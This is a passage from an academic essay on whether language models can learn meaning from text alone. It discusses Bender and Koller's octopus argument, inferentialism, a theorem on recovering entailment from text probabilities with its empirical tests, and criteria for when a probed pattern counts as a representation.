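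2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Forms alone don't provide enough information to learn which intents or conventional meanings go with them.

They illustrate the third premise with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

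The octopus handles small talk well. It has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires knowing which things the words refer to.

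Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much more sensible advice, so the bear question is no longer a good way to expose a lack of meaning. (They also learn from more than text, as discussed below.) The catapult example still illustrates the main point that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it were shown one.

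Bender and Koller also argue that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say and, without meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can learn general rules without learning what the symbols refer to. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a small network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts contained only moves and left out a quarter of the possible game tree. On games that included the missing part, 99.98% of the network's moves were legal, which memorisation can't explain.

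The argument does not apply to many of the encoders in the earlier experiments. Bender and Koller accept that inference datasets contain more than form, because their labels specify how the meanings of two texts are related. The argument therefore does not cover InferSent, which learned from such labels, though it does cover an autoencoder that only reproduces sentences.

### Replies to the premises

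Some replies deny the first premise. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of many expressions depends mainly on their role in a larger mental theory, not on what they refer to. Abzianidze and colleagues connect this "conceptual role" view with research on how children learn words such as "think" and "believe". Nobody can point to a belief, so children rely heavily on the sentences in which these words appear. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models may already have something like human meanings, and that a connection to the world would enrich those meanings but is not required for them.

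The reply works better for "believe" than for "coconut". Someone who knows that coconuts are fruits, grow on palms and have hard shells knows a lot about the word's role, but may still be unable to recognise one. Piantadosi and Hill can say that this person knows the meaning incompletely, but on Bender and Koller's view the person lacks the essential part.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, objects to the sharp division between form and meaning that the first two premises depend on. Even a program that shuffles symbols has to identify each symbol and its position before it can apply a rule, and Havlík counts this as "minimal semantic contents". This seems too weak to answer Bender and Koller. Their octopus can also tell the word "coconut" from "rope", but they ask whether it knows what either word stands for.

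The second premise is false for many current systems. Chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and CLIP learned from captions paired with images. Bender and Koller allow for this, since they expect a system to learn as much meaning as its additional data reveal.

Other replies dispute the third premise. Abzianidze and colleagues point out that people who are blind from birth still learn language, so vision is not necessary for meaning. But they have other senses and talk with others about a shared world, so the example doesn't show that text alone is enough. Havlík reports that Anders Søgaard considers referential meaning available to language models under certain conditions, although Søgaard still thinks pointing at things is important for understanding.

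Christopher Potts avoids the premises. As Abzianidze and colleagues explain, he asks whether language models can achieve robust, general abilities to answer questions, reason and translate, and treats these abilities as the measure of understanding. This makes the question testable, but only by setting aside what Bender and Koller meant by "meaning".

### Truth conditions and inference

Semanticists disagree about whether truth or inference is more basic. On the referential view, a sentence's meaning consists of its truth conditions, the situations in which it is true. Entailment follows from these, since one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. On the inferential view, a sentence's meaning is determined by what follows from it and what it follows from, and understanding the sentence means knowing these relations. Abzianidze and colleagues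 add that the views differ mainly in which notion they use to explain the other, and that most semanticists probably hold a view in between.

A successful inference probe counts for little on the referential view because entailment doesn't determine truth conditions. Let *S* and *T* be the sets of possible worlds in which two sentences are true, and let *π* be any function that swaps worlds around, one for one. Then

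*S* ⊆ *T* if and only if *π*(*S*) ⊆ *π*(*T*).

If we reinterpret every sentence by applying *π* to its set of worlds, all entailments and contradictions stay the same, but most sentences are then about something else. Bowman, Potts and Manning's networks are a simple example. They learned that "*p*₁ and *p*₂" entails "*p*₁", although no one had specified what *p*₁ was about. On the referential view, even a network that performed this task perfectly would not capture the meaning of any formula.

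A colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick, described by Yetman, suggests how such a structure could become connected to something outside it. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, such as orange, from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every pair was wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs, it scored only 13%. The model had evidently learned how colour names relate to one another, but it needed the examples to determine which code went with which name, and it adapted to the rotated codes just as well as to the real ones.

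Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, describes what vectors would need to satisfy the referential view. Someone who understands a language can evaluate whether a sentence is true of a given situation, including a new one. A single point in a vector space doesn't provide this ability. Emerson suggests representing a word's meaning as a region of the space, or as a classifier that decides whether the word applies to a given object. The equivalent for a sentence would take a situation as input, whereas a pair classifier takes another sentence and so never tests this ability. CLIP comes closer because it compares captions with images, but its errors with "no dog" show that this comparison can still get truth conditions wrong.

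The same probe result is much better evidence on the inferential view, which holds that a sentence's meaning is its inferential role. If a classifier could work out everything that follows from a sentence using only the sentence's vector, the vector would preserve the sentence's meaning. But existing probes test only a small part of an inferential role. Much reasoning uses several premises together. For example, "The cat or the dog is outside" and "The dog is not outside" together imply that the cat is outside, although neither premise implies it alone. A classifier could label every single-premise inference correctly and still be unable to handle this one. And if a classifier guesses the label from the word "nobody" in the hypothesis, its success isn't evidence of inference on either view.

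### Inferentialism about language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, defend a version of the inferential view for chatbots. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, which explains meaning through norms of inference among the users of a language rather than through reference to the world or a speaker's mental states. They consider this an advantage because it lets them discuss what a chatbot's sentences mean without first deciding whether it has intentions. They also propose that truth for language models rests on consensus, and they identify training on human ratings as one source of norms.

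Arai and Tsugawa reject the truth-conditional alternative partly because it would imply that language models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. But Bender and Koller believe exactly that, so this reason won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Arai and Tsugawa.

Bender and Koller also object to the argument that, because meaning is use, a model can learn meaning from text. Philosophers who say that meaning is use, they argue, are talking about people using language to convey intents to one another, not about how often words occur together in a corpus. The objection also applies to Brandom's norms, because predicting which inferences people accept is different from being answerable for one's own claims, as a speaker is when someone asks for reasons. Arai and Tsugawa themselves acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way language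 models process text, and they call for more empirical work.

Yetman's conclusion that internal representations partly drive the behaviour of language models is compatible with Arai and Tsugawa's description of these models as anti-representationalist. Yetman discusses states inside a network and leaves open whether they represent the world or only text, while Arai and Tsugawa deny that the meaning of words depends on representing the world. A network could have internal representations of grammar or board positions even if inferentialism were the right theory of meaning.

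The defence is harder to apply to sentence encoders, because they don't make claims or give reasons, and people don't usually rate their answers. The closest thing to a norm in their training is an annotator's inference label. Inferentialists therefore have some reason to treat an encoder trained on SNLI, which has such labels, differently from one trained to translate, even when probes on the two score equally well.

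### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

Bender and Koller's third premise is partly a claim about how much information text contains, which can be examined mathematically. In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen showed that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts reveal whether one sentence entails another. Merrill, Wu and colleagues later tested the idea in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). They explain it with the example of a person who says "I have two cats". This person is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation because it is consistent with the first sentence and adds information. The meanings of sentences therefore partly determine which ones occur together.

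The theorem concerns "Gricean speakers", named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described principles of cooperative conversation. Suppose a speaker with beliefs *w* has just said *x*. The probability that the next sentence is *y* is proportional to

exp(*α* *i*(*y* | *x*, *w*) − *c*(*y*)).

Here *i* is the information that *y* gives a listener who has already heard *x*, *c* is the cost of saying *y*, and *α* is the weight the speaker puts on information. If *x* entails *y*, then *i* is zero. If the speaker believes *y* is false, then *i* is minus infinity, so the speaker never says *y*. The theorem also assumes that the texts come from many such speakers with different beliefs, and that an ideal language model has learned the exact probability of every text.

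Write *p*(*xy*) for the probability that a text begins with *x* and then *y*, and *p*(*x*$) for the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The test score is

*Ê*(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$)] − log [*p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)].

The first ratio compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. The second makes the same comparison after *y* itself, where repeating *y* is certainly redundant. The effort of producing *y* affects both ratios equally, so it cancels out. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself, and the score is zero.

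Here is a small example. Speakers who have just said "I have two cats" can stop, add "I have a cat" or add "I have a dog". Half of them have a dog, and the listener knows this proportion. Let *α* be 2, and let the cost of a sentence make a redundant one a tenth as likely as stopping. If stopping has weight 1, "I have a cat" has weight 0.1. For a dog owner, "I have a dog" rules out half the possibilities, so its information is log 2 and its weight is 0.1 × exp(2 log 2) = 0.4. For anyone else its weight is 0. Dividing each weight by the total for that kind of speaker gives these probabilities:

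| What comes next | Speaker has a dog | Speaker has no dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text ends | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.788 |
| "I have a cat" | 0.067 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| "I have a dog" | 0.267 | 0 | 0.133 |

After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" is a tenth as likely as stopping. The ratio is the same after "I have a cat" itself, so the score is log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 0, which is correct because having two cats entails having a cat. "I have a dog" is 0.133/0.788 = 0.169 times as likely as stopping after "I have two cats", and 0.1 times as likely after itself. Its score is therefore log 0.169 − log 0.1 = 0.53, and the positive value correctly indicates no entailment.

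The test can also give a score of zero when *x* does not entail *y* but *y* is very unlikely to be true given *x*. Suppose only one speaker in eleven has a dog. The sentence is now so informative (its weight is 0.1 × 11² = 12.1) that dog owners say it 91.7% of the time. Averaged over all speakers, it comes next with probability 0.083, and the text ends with probability 0.833. The ratio is 0.1, so the score is exactly zero. Merrill and colleagues mention an erratum to the theorem about cases of this kind.

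The theorem shows that, if speakers behave as assumed, text can contain more information about meaning than the octopus example suggests. But the theorem is about recovering entailment, and the swapped worlds above show that entailment doesn't determine what sentences are about. Bender and Koller could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that text alone connects words to the world, while an inferentialist could take it as evidence that meaning can be learned from text.

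### The formula on real language models

Merrill and colleagues applied the formula to six families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used four broad inference datasets, including MNLI, and artificial datasets for particular constructions. They measured how often the score ranked a random entailed pair above a random pair without entailment. A random score would do this half the time.

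The theory predicts that entailed pairs have lower scores than other pairs, close to zero, but they had higher scores on all four broad datasets. When higher scores were counted as evidence of entailment, the test did better than chance and better than a length-only baseline, and it worked better for models that were better at predicting text. The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictions. Among the artificial sets, pairs with quantifiers, passives and datives ("gave her the book") showed the same reversal. Pairs with "and" and "or" followed the original prediction, and pairs with numbers mostly did too.

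Merrill and colleagues also had a regression learn the best weights for the four log-probabilities in the formula. The weights for *p*(*xy*) and *p*(*x*$) came out close to those of the reversed test, while those for *p*(*yy*) and *p*(*y*$) were generally smaller. Transformers tend to copy earlier text, so they may overestimate how often people repeat a sentence. (Ordinary text contains few such repetitions, so training gives a model little reason to estimate their probability well.)

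One explanation for the reversal is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five before them. After checking the results by hand, they found that the proportion of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a news collection. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce one at most once in about 22,000 cases (exp(10)). About 44% of the examples repeated something, and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after a detailed complaint.

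People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues derived a version of the test that corrects for this by repeating *x* several times before *y*, but it still worked only in reverse. They find it more promising that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process. If hearing *x* lowers the cost of *y* by Δ(*x*, *y*), the score becomes

*Ê*(*x*, *y*) = *E*(*x*, *y*) + Δ(*x*, *y*) − Δ(*y*, *y*),

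where *E* is the score for an ordinary Gricean speaker. A premise often explains what it entails, so a large Δ(*x*, *y*) could push entailed pairs above the others. However, this doesn't predict which constructions should reverse the test, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge.

A simpler explanation may be that the reversed score measures relatedness as much as entailment. Entailed hypotheses often share words and a topic with the premise, and language models assign higher probability to text that stays on topic. The length baseline doesn't rule out this explanation. Either way, the experiment shows that text probabilities in real models correlate with entailment, but not for the reason the theorem gives.

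### When a pattern counts as a representation

Even without a theory of meaning, one can ask whether a pattern that a probe finds represents anything. Yetman discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for calling a pattern of activity in a network a representation of a property:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a task.
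- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Yetman keeps the first criterion and makes the second more specific. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable behaviour that still works when conditions change slightly, and the pattern must play a causal role in that behaviour. A street map meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent this to a driver, because the driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

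Yetman doesn't require that a representation be capable of error. A map that is correct only about the highways works for a driver who stays on them, while an accurate map misleads a driver who reads it the wrong way round. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but not that a representation could be incapable of error, since either map could be wrong about a street.

A trained pair classifier can show that the first criterion is met. If it beats suitable baselines on new pairs, the two vectors carry information about the labels, though that information may come from cues in the hypothesis alone. The criterion is easy to meet, since even an untrained encoder's vectors can carry such information. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so one vector usually can't settle whether it holds for a particular pair, but the hypothesis's vector can make one label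 more likely. Each vector can at most represent something about its own sentence, such as what that sentence negates.

Because the encoder is frozen, the classifier's success doesn't show what information the encoder uses. If we treat the encoder and classifier as one system, that system does use the vectors, but its accuracy doesn't show which information in them it relies on. Finding that out requires interventions like those described earlier.

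Misrepresentation is the hardest to establish. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates negated from affirmative sentences, and the vector for "The dog failed to bark" falls on the affirmative side. The vector is wrong if the direction stands for negation in general, but right if it stands for the word "not". An apparent mistake by a pair classifier is just as ambiguous, because the error may be in the vector, the classifier or the annotated label. Showing that the vector is wrong requires evidence of what the direction stands for, such as a system that consistently treats the sentence as if the dog had barked.

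Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether representations are specific to a task. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a pattern may represent negation for SNLI but not for search. Yetman thinks this is too limited, because a map of Toronto helps explain how someone makes any trip across the city, not just one. Bender and Koller similarly argue that conventional meaning doesn't depend on the task, so researchers should test for it across tasks. For a sentence vector, researchers could find a negation direction using one set of inference labels, change the vector along it, and check whether separately trained systems for inference, search and paraphrase all respond as if the sentence had been negated.
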